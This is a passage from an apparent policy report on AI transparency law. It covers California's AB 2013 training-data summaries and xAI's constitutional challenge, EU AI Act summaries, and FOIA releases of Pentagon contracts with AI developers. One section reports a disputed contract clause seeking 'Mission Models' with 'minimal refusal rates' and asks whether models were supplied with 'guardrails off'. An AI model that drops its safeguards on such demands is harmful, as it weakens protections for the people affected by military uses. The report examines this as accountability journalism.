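OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems together. It lists publicly available data, data obtained through partners, information from users, trainers and researchers, and synthetic data (data generated for training rather than collected). OpenAI gives the size as "trillions of tokens" (a token is a word or part of one). The company says the data helps its systems understand human language and the world, which would be true of almost any chatbot's training data.

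The law firm Goodwin (2026) considers Anthropic's summary more structured than OpenAI's. Sokhansanj considers both summaries general, especially OpenAI's. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that both stopped well short of describing individual datasets.

xAI posted its summary on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued California, in the same document as its safety framework. It also names only broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. xAI calls this a precaution and says it reveals no trade secrets.

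These summaries can still help a monitor answer simple questions. For example, a summary may contradict a company's claim that it never trains on customers' conversations. But a single summary covering all of a company's systems cannot show what changed between two models, and a description like "publicly available data" does not help an illustrator find out whether a developer used her drawings.

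The summaries are also a poor guide to safety. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done this unless it describes its data. A developer could disclose the removal under the topic of data cleaning, but it could probably also satisfy the law by writing only that it filters data for quality and safety.

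### Does the law take xAI's trade secrets?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The Supreme Court held in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984) that this protection can cover trade secrets. In its January 2026 *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, xAI argued that the sources and size of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them are trade secrets. A rival that learned which sources xAI used could acquire the same data, and California offers no compensation.

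xAI makes this claim in two ways. It first treats disclosure as an outright seizure, because the owner of a trade secret has a right to exclude others from it and publication destroys that right. Its fallback is the balancing test that courts apply to regulations that reduce the value of property. That test considers the owner's reasonable expectations, its economic loss and the character of the government's action. xAI says that it began investing in early 2023, before anyone had introduced the bill, and that the law mainly helps competitors because consumers judge a model by its performance.

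The argument about expectations is much stronger for xAI's older models. xAI released Grok-1 and Grok-2 before the governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024, but it released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court found no taking of data that Monsanto had submitted after a law warned that the government might disclose it. The cases differ because Monsanto was applying for permission to sell pesticides, but xAI knew about AB 2013 when it released its 2025 models.

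On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. To obtain a preliminary injunction, xAI had to show that it was likely to win. Bernal accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but he found that xAI had mostly described the industry in general. According to the news site PPC Land (2026), the company acknowledged that many developers' datasets overlap. It did not allege that its own were unique, unusually large, or distinctively cleaned.

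A company can't easily describe a secret in a public complaint, but courts can accept evidence under seal, so xAI may be able to fix this part of its case. It would still have to show that the law requires it to reveal the secret. If California accepts the summaries that xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted, xAI will probably lose nothing.

California has not said that it accepts them. It declined to rule out action against xAI, which helped persuade Bernal that the company had standing to sue. AB 2013 also lacks SB 53's rule allowing developers to redact trade secrets, so a developer with a real secret has little in the text to rely on except the term "high-level".

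### Does it compel speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts apply different tests to disclosure laws depending on the kind of speech involved.

| Test | Where it applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone says | A compelling interest, and a rule narrowly tailored to it |
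| Central Hudson (1980) | Commercial speech, mainly restrictions on it | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| Zauderer (1985) | Required commercial statements that are factual and uncontroversial | The rule is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

The most lenient test is named after Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require that disclosure, reasoning that an advertiser has only a minimal interest in withholding facts about his service.

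xAI asked for strict scrutiny. It argued that AB 2013 dictates the content of its speech and favours some viewpoints, because the law exempts security and defence systems and aims to expose biased data. Bernal was unconvinced. He noted that a phrase xAI had quoted about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases" came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and appeared neither in the law nor in any legislator's statement.

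Bernal concluded that the summaries are probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products. He applied Central Hudson because the Supreme Court has rarely applied Zauderer outside misleading advertising. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use information about training data. But he thought evidence might later show that high-level summaries have limited use, or that California had demanded more than it needed. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, which was not enough for an injunction.

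### Why X Corp. won against an earlier law

xAI's best precedent is X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against a disclosure law for social media companies. That law, AB 587, required companies to report whether and how they moderated categories of content such as hate speech and disinformation.

The court accepted that a platform's existing terms of service might be commercial speech. But it said that a company explaining its approach to the state's chosen categories would be giving opinions on intensely debated political questions. The court therefore treated the required reports as non-commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and found that the law would probably fail.

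Most of AB 2013 differs from AB 587 because it requires facts, such as the date on which a company collected a dataset, rather than opinions. It comes closest to AB 587 where it requires developers to state their purpose in cleaning data. A developer that had removed material it considered politically slanted might have to explain a contested judgment. Even then, AB 2013 does not require the developer to use the state's categories, and the developer could probably describe its purpose in neutral terms.

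SB 53 may be more vulnerable to this argument because it requires companies to describe their approach to catastrophic risk, which involves more judgment than listing data sources. Sokhansanj warns that xAI's broader theories could threaten both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

### The arguments on appeal

xAI appealed in March. Its opening brief called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied in July that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. xAI answered that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

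Several outside groups filed friend-of-the-court briefs. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), an American nonprofit, wrote one with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups. They compare the summaries to ingredient labels and note that xAI's own lawyers compared training data to ingredients when arguing about trade secrets.

According to the brief, xAI argues that commercial speech means only speech that proposes a transaction, and that the company has no economic motive to publish the summaries. The coalition replies that the Supreme Court said only that commercial speech is "usually defined" that way. It adds that drug makers have no motive to publish side effects either, yet the law requires them to.

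The two sides also disagree about PhRMA v. Stolfi (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law on drug prices. xAI objects that drug makers report to a state agency under that law, whereas AB 2013 makes developers address the public directly. The coalition answers that the Oregon agency publishes the reports anyway. But the agency withholds confidential trade secrets, and AB 2013 has no such exception. Stolfi therefore helps California more on compelled speech than on the taking of trade secrets.

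In CTIA v. City of Berkeley (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that Zauderer applies even when a disclosure law is not meant to prevent deception. If the judges follow that decision, California will face an easier test than the one Bernal applied. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, also calls for a relaxed standard in a brief described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

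The coalition is less convincing about what the summaries would achieve. It argues, for example, that they would help the public find out whether a model was trained on datasets known to contain images of child sexual abuse. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026), which shares an author with the brief, notes that outside researchers found such images in a widely used dataset because they could inspect it. A summary that named the dataset would give the public a useful warning, but the summaries from OpenAI and xAI describe only broad groups of sources.

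If California tells the court that a few general paragraphs are enough, the burden on xAI looks small, but so does the benefit to consumers. If it demands the names of datasets, the summaries become more useful, but xAI's trade-secret claim becomes stronger.

### Is it too vague?

xAI also argues that AB 2013 is unconstitutionally vague because a developer cannot tell what it requires. The law does not define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI says its summary might have to be "100 words or 100 pages". The 12 topics are only a minimum. One part of the law refers to data used to train a system and another to data used in its development, which may be a much larger set.

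Bernal found that the list of topics makes the requirement reasonably clear, and that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty. He wrote that a list can be open-ended without being unconstitutional. He postponed the question of how training data differs from development data until the court had more evidence.

Guidance from the attorney general could settle many of these questions. Without it, developers have mostly interpreted unclear requirements in their own favour and written less, and monitors have no agreed standard for judging whether a summary is adequate.

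### Where the case stands

The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's challenge and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate. But Popular AI reports that one judge, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

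The court had not published a decision by 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case. The appeal concerns only whether to block AB 2013 temporarily, so a win for California would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

### The EU's standard form

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models, including open-source ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train them. The European Commission released a template for these summaries in July 2025 that gives companies much less freedom over format than AB 2013 does.

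| | California's AB 2013 | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The developer's own text on 12 topics | A standard form |
| Size of the data | General ranges or estimates | A broad band for each type of data |
| Public datasets | "Sources or owners", with no stated level of detail | Large datasets by name |
| Scraped websites | No specific requirement | The most heavily scraped domains |
| Licensed data | Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets | Whether it has licences from rights holders |
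| Maximum fine | $2,500 per violation, under a general law | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Developers must list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took from each. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large newspaper could therefore discover that a developer had scraped its site, though a small blog probably could not.

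The size bands are less informative. For text, the middle band runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens, so the amount of training text for two models in that band could differ by a factor of almost 10,000.

The EU duty to publish training-data summaries has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before the duty took effect. The Commission gained the power to fine developers on 2 August 2026.

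OpenAI seems to have waited for that last deadline. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is marked version 1 and dated 30 July 2026, although OpenAI released the model in December 2025. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is also marked version 1 and dated 29 July, three months after that model's system card. Under the template, a summary should be public by the time a new model goes on the EU market, so both were late unless OpenAI had posted earlier copies.

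OpenAI published its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 2 September. OpenAI states that the summary's description of the types and quantities of data also applies to all later releases in the model's lifecycle, so a later release without a new summary does not necessarily mean the company missed a deadline.

Neither law created a central register of summaries, and there seems to be no published count of how many developers have complied. Researchers could produce a count by checking each company's website against a list of its models, but judging whether the summaries are accurate would require access to the training data.

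### What the Commission receives but does not publish

Developers give the Commission's AI Office far more information than they give the public. The office can ask for a model's technical documentation, which describes its training data in more detail than the public summary does. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the office.

Companies can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter also send the office their safety framework and a report on each covered model, with its risk assessment, test results and safeguards. They have to publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

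Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and others who apply the law to keep the information they obtain confidential, particularly trade secrets and source code. It allows exceptions, such as for legal proceedings, but gives the public no right to read a safety report.

Any EU citizen, or any person or organisation based in the EU, can still use Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's access-to-documents law, to request documents the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer. Like FOIA with its trade-secret exemption, the regulation protects commercial interests. It also protects inspections and investigations. Both protections apply unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The protection for public security has no such exception, so the Commission could use it to withhold, for example, details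 of how a model helped with a biological weapon.

A request for a complete safety report would therefore probably fail, or produce a heavily redacted copy. A request for correspondence about a late report, minutes of meetings with a company, or a list of the reports received has a better chance. Such documents could show whether a developer met its deadlines without revealing how its model works. If the Commission refuses, the requester can ask it to reconsider, and then complain to the European Ombudsman or go to court.

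### Researchers' access to platforms and AI models

Researchers who study social media have a stronger right to company data under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. Article 40 covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, and can protect the data. The project must study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, or the company's efforts to reduce them.

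If the regulator approves, it requires the company to provide the data, including non-public data. The company can object that disclosure would expose trade secrets or create a serious security problem, but it must then propose another way to provide the data or other data that would serve the purpose. The researchers must publish their results free of charge. This procedure has been fully available only since October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect.

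Article 40 also gives researchers, including those at nonprofits, access to data already public on the platform. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing this access.

The AI Act gives researchers no equivalent right. The closest counterpart is a scientific panel of independent experts, which can warn the AI Office about a dangerous model and ask the Commission to demand information from the developer. The Commission can also appoint experts to evaluate a model. But these experts work on the Commission's behalf under a duty of confidentiality, and academics outside the panel cannot use its powers. The Code of Practice asks companies to give some outside evaluators free access to their models, but the companies set the criteria for choosing them.

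The Digital Services Act could cover some AI products. The Commission has considered whether ChatGPT's search feature is large enough to count as a very large search engine. If it is, vetted researchers could request data on the risks it creates, such as data on how it answers questions about elections. They would probably find it much harder to obtain records of how OpenAI trained the underlying model or tested it before release.

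## Obtaining the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies

AI developers rarely publish their military contracts, but the US Department of Defense keeps copies, and anyone can request them under FOIA. A lawsuit described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* forced the release of parts of the department's agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The government blacked out much of the text, then said it had released the wrong version of the document that attracted the most attention.

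### How much money the Pentagon committed

The Pentagon regularly publishes lists of its larger new contracts. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) includes a $200 million agreement with OpenAI to develop prototype AI for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". On 14 July, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, xAI and OpenAI, including the OpenAI agreement listed in June.

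A ceiling is the most the government can spend under an agreement without raising the limit, and an obligation is money the government has legally committed. The June notice gives both figures for OpenAI. The Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 at the start, or 1% of the ceiling.

In March 2026 the journalist Jack Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, contrasted this $2 million with the widespread reports of a $200 million contract. He had found that another part of the military, US Cyber Command, had a $3.5 million agreement with OpenAI, which he called the company's largest public payout from the federal government.

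Procurement records support both of Poulson's figures. HigherGov, a company that republishes federal contract data, dates the Cyber Command agreement to 16 October 2025. Its record *HB00012690001* lists the full $3.5 million as obligated and describes the work as "AI platform training". For the larger award, *HQ08832590012* lists $1,999,999, one dollar more than the Pentagon announced, and an end date that officials moved from June 2026 to June 2027. Those changes show that somebody amended the agreement, but not what the new terms were.

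The same record lists the agreement's potential value as $1,999,999, and the $200 million figure appears only in the text copied from the Pentagon's announcement. Sorting OpenAI's contracts by value would therefore place this well-known agreement below the contract that nobody had noticed.

Poulson also points out that the Cyber Command agreement was active on 2 March 2026, when OpenAI announced that military intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would not use its services. Cyber Command and the NSA have shared a leader, and Paul Nakasone, who formerly led both, sits on OpenAI's board. But the Cyber Command agreement doesn't contradict the announcement, because Cyber Command is a military command rather than an intelligence agency and OpenAI was describing a different agreement. Only the text of the Cyber Command agreement could show whether "AI platform training"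 means teaching staff to use a chatbot or something much closer to cyber operations.

### Agreements outside the normal rules

Both awards are other transaction agreements, which the Pentagon can make without following the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's standard purchasing rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, explains in *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) that officials and companies can negotiate the terms from a "blank sheet of paper". Congress gave the Pentagon this freedom to attract firms that found ordinary military contracts too slow and complicated, or worried about losing their intellectual property.

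The Pentagon's obligations under such prototype and production agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. In March 2025 the defence secretary made these agreements the default for buying much of the department's software, and in April the president ordered the Pentagon to prefer them more generally. GAO warns that they can reduce accountability and transparency, including oversight of what contractors spend.

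Other transaction agreements lack standard terms, so a monitor who hasn't read one can assume very little about what it contains. With an ordinary contract, a monitor can look up many of the clauses in the published regulation even if the government refuses to release the document.

GAO's figures also show that an agreement's ceiling can be far higher than the amount the Pentagon obligates. The Army gave Microsoft an agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets, but later cut the programme back. From 2021 to 2024, the Pentagon obligated $1.7 billion to Microsoft under all its prototype and production agreements of this type.

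A small prototype agreement can lead to a much larger purchase. If companies competed for the agreement and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can buy the product at scale from the same company without another competition, through either a second other transaction agreement or a standard contract. GAO found that the Pentagon did not systematically track which standard contracts had grown out of prototypes, so someone monitoring one of the 2025 awards might not be able to find a larger contract that followed from it.

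### What the procurement databases omit

Poulson blames the databases for the lack of attention to the Cyber Command agreement, and official pages mostly support him. He writes that other transaction agreements are exempt from USAspending.gov, the government's main public site for spending data, but the legal position is less clear. According to *Federal Information Transparency* (Arkin, 2026), GAO's testimony to a Senate committee, the law neither lists these agreements among the awards agencies must report nor excludes them. The Treasury thinks agencies should not report them, while the White House budget office has issued no specific guidance.

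In practice, many are missing. Arkin's team found $77.5 billion in agreements that the Pentagon reported to another federal site, SAM.gov, between 2021 and 2025 but not to USAspending.gov. GAO has suggested that Congress consider requiring agencies to report them.

Poulson's complaint about logins is correct. The public could search contract records on FPDS.gov without an account until 24 February 2026, when the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs these systems, moved the search to SAM.gov. Users must now sign in even to see public data, though anyone can create an account, according to GSA's *Contract Awards in SAM.gov*. GSA's *FPDS.gov Decommissions on February 24, 2026* (2026) says people who would rather not sign in can use USAspending.gov instead, but that site is a poor substitute for finding the Pentagon's AI agreements because it lacks so many of them.

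He is also right about the limits on automated access. By default, GSA allows a member of the public with no official role in SAM.gov ten automated requests a day, compared with 1,000 for someone with a role. Ten is probably enough to check a few known agreements for amendments, but a survey of the whole database would be very slow, and Poulson's discovery suggests that outsiders find unannounced agreements through such surveys.

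Poulson's most alarming claim, which is harder to confirm, is that a security researcher, Ronald Lovelace, inserted two false $1 subawards to OpenAI into official databases to demonstrate a weakness. A subaward is money that the recipient of a federal award passes to another organisation. Lovelace says he reported the problem to GSA's inspector general in mid-2025, but the entries were still public when Poulson wrote. The inspector general did not answer Poulson's questions about them.

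GAO has not confirmed those two entries, but it has found less plausible ones. Arkin describes a subaward recorded as $1 quintillion and five others recorded as larger than the US economy. Real subawards are also often missing. GAO estimated that about 70% of awards in one stage of two small-business research programmes involved a subcontractor or consultant, but only 10% of those it reviewed had any subaward data on USAspending.gov. A monitor should therefore not rely on this data alone to report that a developer has or has not received a subaward.

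A search under a developer's name can miss its work for several other reasons. SAM.gov covers only unclassified contract actions, and Toh and Ayoub (2026) note in *The Business of Military AI* that military bodies with intelligence missions may classify some or all of their AI spending. About half of the Pentagon's money for prototypes under other transaction agreements goes through consortia, and the database may list a consortium's manager as the vendor. The military also uses developers' models inside other companies' products. CDAO's announcement mentions models available through the Army's Ask Sage workspace and the Maven Smart System, which Palantir runs. Payments for these products would normally appear under the supplier's name.

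### The Intercept's lawsuit

The databases list contract amounts, dates and short descriptions, but not terms. The terms became publicly contentious in early 2026 because the Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out over limits on military use and OpenAI had quickly signed its own deal. That March, The Intercept (2026) reported that neither the Pentagon nor OpenAI would release the OpenAI contract.

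The Intercept sought the documents under FOIA, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, the nonprofit that later supported California in xAI's appeal. Agencies normally have 20 working days to answer a request, but GAO has found persistent delays and large backlogs across the government. A requester who sues can ask a judge to set a timetable and review whatever the agency withholds.

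The request covered only final, executed contracts and asked the Pentagon to leave out drafts. This was sensible because the file on a negotiated agreement may hold many versions, and a reporter who receives them all must work out which one the parties signed.

By September 2026 the lawsuit had produced more than 400 pages. They included the 2025 agreements with all four companies and later amendments, many of them heavily redacted. Only one document, OpenAI's, concerned the use of a company's models on classified networks. The Intercept was still waiting for the other contractors' equivalent documents.

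### What the 400 pages revealed

Besides providing access to software, all four companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and brief it on their models' performance and likely future applications. In return, they could receive military test datasets and briefings on missions and threats. Google would also brief the Pentagon on how America's adversaries use AI. Engineers and policy experts from each company would join officials in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations.

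The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessments would serve the public better. As with the safety frameworks, the developer decides which dangers to report. But the Pentagon, as a customer, can also test the models itself, and the released text doesn't show how much weight the Pentagon gives the companies' forecasts.

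Another provision describes refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, sees a conflict between this work and the "red lines" on autonomous weapons that Anthropic and OpenAI have since defended. The wording shows that the companies agreed to work in a sensitive area, but not that they agreed to build weapons that choose their own targets, since the military also uses autonomous systems for tasks such as reconnaissance.

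An amendment to OpenAI's agreement dated 27 February 2026 allows the company's engineers to work inside the military, including in "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands. It has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government fully redacted. The Intercept found no such section in the documents about Google and xAI. Its absence is weak evidence that those companies have less oversight, because the Pentagon had not yet released their agreements for classified networks, where such a section would be most likely to appear.

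### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

Commercial chatbots refuse some requests, such as those for help choosing airstrike targets. One of the released documents, amendment P00003, required OpenAI to test and refine "Mission Models" for national security work. It defined them as models that "have minimal refusal rates".

The file also contained a page that OpenAI and the government had signed on 6 February, which indicated that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of P00003. Nothing in the file was marked as a draft. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes what happened when its reporters tried to confirm the document:

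1. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed and executed version.
2. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer asked it to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.
3. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested that the document might be a draft and promised a full account of the mistake. He then stopped responding.
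4. Days later, the lawyer wrote that it "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, without giving a date.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the Pentagon had proposed the wording and that OpenAI had rejected it and "never agreed" to such language. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase did not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

The Pentagon's statement is narrower than OpenAI's. If OpenAI had signed the clause on 6 February and the two sides had removed it three weeks later, the Pentagon's statement would still be true but OpenAI's would be false. The amendment of 27 February doesn't show whether this happened, because it has the same heading about Mission Models but the government redacted all the text beneath it.

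Someone at the Pentagon probably filed an early draft with the signed page. OpenAI would be taking a considerable risk by flatly denying a clause that a judge could later order the government to release. The lawyer's reversal fits either explanation, since OpenAI was well placed to spot a mistake and had good reason to want the document withdrawn.

TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, published on 13 September, does not mention a corrected contract, and none appears to have become public by early December.

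### Establishing what a document is

A FOIA release is good evidence that an agency held a document, but weaker evidence that the document took effect. Even when the requester asks only for final versions, the agency's staff may pick the wrong file. The lawyer's confirmation should have settled the question, but a lawyer usually relies on what the agency's staff say.

Before publishing, a monitor can check that the signed page identifies the text it approves by more than an amendment number, since a draft and the final version can share one. Page numbers, dates and file names may show whether the page and the text belong together. The procurement database lists each reported amendment, so it can help confirm that an amendment with that number took effect and when, but not what it contained. Agencies are normally supposed to consult a company before releasing what may be its confidential business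 information, so a reporter could ask whether OpenAI had seen the file and objected.

If the status is still disputed, the requester can ask the agency to identify the executed version in a sworn declaration. Officials often submit such declarations in FOIA cases to justify withholding information, and deliberately lying in one is a crime.

Some findings don't depend on whether OpenAI accepted the wording. OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed it, so both sides' accounts are consistent with the claim that the military asked for a model that rarely refused. The Intercept's headline makes only that claim. To report that OpenAI had agreed, The Intercept would have needed the executed contract.

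Other outlets can easily lose this distinction when they repeat a story. TechRadar's subheading calls the documents "leaked", although its article correctly explains that the government released them. A reader who believed the subheading might assume an insider had chosen the document for a reason, when the dispute is about whether an official sent it by mistake.

### The legal grounds for the redactions

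According to The Intercept, the government cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality to justify redacting the new deliverables. Claims like these usually rest on three of FOIA's nine exemptions. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, and Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a company or other outside source.

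For decades, courts often asked whether releasing commercial information would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019), a case that began when a South Dakota newspaper asked how much money individual shops received through the food stamp programme. The majority held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

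AI developers can meet this standard fairly easily for their prices or the technical details of their models. It is harder to apply to terms the government wrote, because Exemption 4 protects only information obtained from someone outside the government. If the Pentagon proposed the phrase "minimal refusal rates", as OpenAI says, it was not OpenAI's confidential information. The same argument could apply to clauses the Pentagon offered to all four companies, though terms both sides negotiated are harder to classify.

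Since 2016, an agency relying on most exemptions has also had to show foreseeable harm, meaning that it reasonably expects disclosure to harm an interest the exemption protects, unless another law prohibits disclosure. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York held that under Exemption 4 the relevant harm is to the company's commercial or financial interests. The ruling restores part of the requirement to show harm, which companies no longer had to meet after *Argus Leader*. Agencies can reply that the Trade Secrets Act already forbids officials to disclose such information, but courts have differed on that argument.

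A defence statute, 10 U.S.C. 4021, gives additional protection to the documents companies submit to win other transaction agreements. For five years after the Pentagon receives them, FOIA cannot force it to release a company's proposal, the supporting documents, or business plans and technical information submitted in confidence. For the documents behind OpenAI's June 2025 award, the protection would last until about the middle of 2030. The statute does not protect the agreement itself, although the Pentagon could try to use it to redact any part copied from the proposal.

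A requester can also challenge redactions that are too broad, because FOIA requires agencies to release any part of a document they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The fully redacted "System Oversight" section is an obvious one to challenge. It may describe classified procedures, but it is less likely that every sentence does, including any about who is responsible for oversight.

Judges sometimes reject the Pentagon's explanations for withholding records. When a journalist requested records about the department's use of AI, it withheld 5,000 pages under an exemption for critical infrastructure information. In September 2024 a federal judge in Washington ruled that the Pentagon had not adequately explained how the request involved such information, according to Mealey's *DOD Must Explain FOIA Exemption In AI Usage Case, Judge Says* (2024). The judge did not order the Pentagon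 to release the pages, and the department could still offer a better explanation.

### OpenAI's account and the contract text

OpenAI has published parts of its agreement for classified networks. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, sets out three red lines and quotes several clauses. The quoted clauses are narrower than the red lines. OpenAI published the document on 28 February, the day after the deal, and added wording on surveillance on 2 March.

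| OpenAI's red line | Contract wording that OpenAI published | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| No directing autonomous weapons | No independently directing them where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control" | Applies only where another rule already requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same rules | Applies only where another rule already requires approval |
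| No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws | Covers deliberate monitoring, including with purchased data, but does not mention data collected incidentally |

The clause on weapons may exclude very little. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is not obviously the same as requiring human control. Besides relying on the clause, OpenAI says that its models run only in the cloud and that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device itself.

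OpenAI also says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so that the government could not loosen the limits by changing the rules. The published clauses give a version date only for the weapons directive. They otherwise refer to "applicable law", "Department policy" and statutes identified by the year Congress passed them. Another part of the contract may fix the rules as they stood in February 2026, but the published clauses don't show whether it does.

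The released documents allow only a few further comparisons. OpenAI says its engineers will be involved in the deployment, and the amendment of 27 February confirms this. But OpenAI presents the engineers as a safeguard, while the released text describes them helping government staff set up and use the system. The engineers could do both, and the redacted oversight section might explain how they would prevent misuse.

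OpenAI also says that it keeps full control of its safety measures and does not provide models with their "guardrails off". An outsider would need the redacted section on Mission Models and the executed version of P00003 to check this. Even a final contract without the disputed phrase would not show how often the military's models refuse requests, which an outsider could learn only from test results or access to the models.

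The surveillance wording of 2 March came after the amendment that The Intercept obtained. On 3 March, Axios reported that OpenAI and the Pentagon had not yet formally signed the new wording, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). Evans has since said that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines, but the public still has to rely on OpenAI's account of the final text.

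A monitor could have found without a lawsuit that OpenAI and the Pentagon described the company's original award differently. When OpenAI announced it in June 2025, its examples included improving health care for service members, simplifying access to purchasing data and supporting cyber defence. The Pentagon's notice that month mentioned warfighting. OpenAI also said then that all uses had to be consistent with its usage policies, whereas the clauses it published in 2026 allow "all lawful purposes", subject to the limits in the table. OpenAI can change its usage policies itself, but it needs the Pentagon's agreement to change the contract.

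### Asking through Congress

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to use eight companies' technology on classified networks. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The announcement gave almost no terms beyond allowing "lawful operational use".

Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, on 6 July asking for the full contract language by 20 July, unclassified as far as practicable. She asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed between 28 February and 1 May. She also asked whether the agreements allowed incidental surveillance, which OpenAI's published wording leaves unclear.

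Unlike The Intercept's request, hers included changes that either side had proposed during negotiations, so a complete answer might show who had suggested which limits and who had refused them. The Intercept had excluded drafts to avoid confusion about which text was final, but clearly labelled drafts can be valuable.

A single senator cannot force the Pentagon to answer. Warren had already written to the department in March and says it still gave no details of the contracts beyond the lawful-use standard. FOIA's exemptions do not authorise agencies to withhold information from Congress, but the executive branch has generally interpreted this as applying to committees, not individual members. A committee could subpoena the agreements and read classified sections that a FOIA requester is unlikely to see, though its members could not freely publish what they read.

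## Reading partnerships from securities filings

Anyone can request a contract that a government agency holds, but AI developers' agreements with cloud providers, chipmakers and investors are private, and they involve far more money than the government contracts. Outsiders learn about them mainly when one of the parties sells shares to the public, because US securities law then requires it to describe its business in detail. Anthropic was private until November 2026, so before then monitors had to read about it in other companies' filings.

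### What partners disclosed while Anthropic was private

In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the research firm Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 filings naming Anthropic in the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) public database between 1 January and 17 July 2026. Anthropic wrote none of them. Most came from investment funds listing their holdings, but a few gave the terms of large deals.

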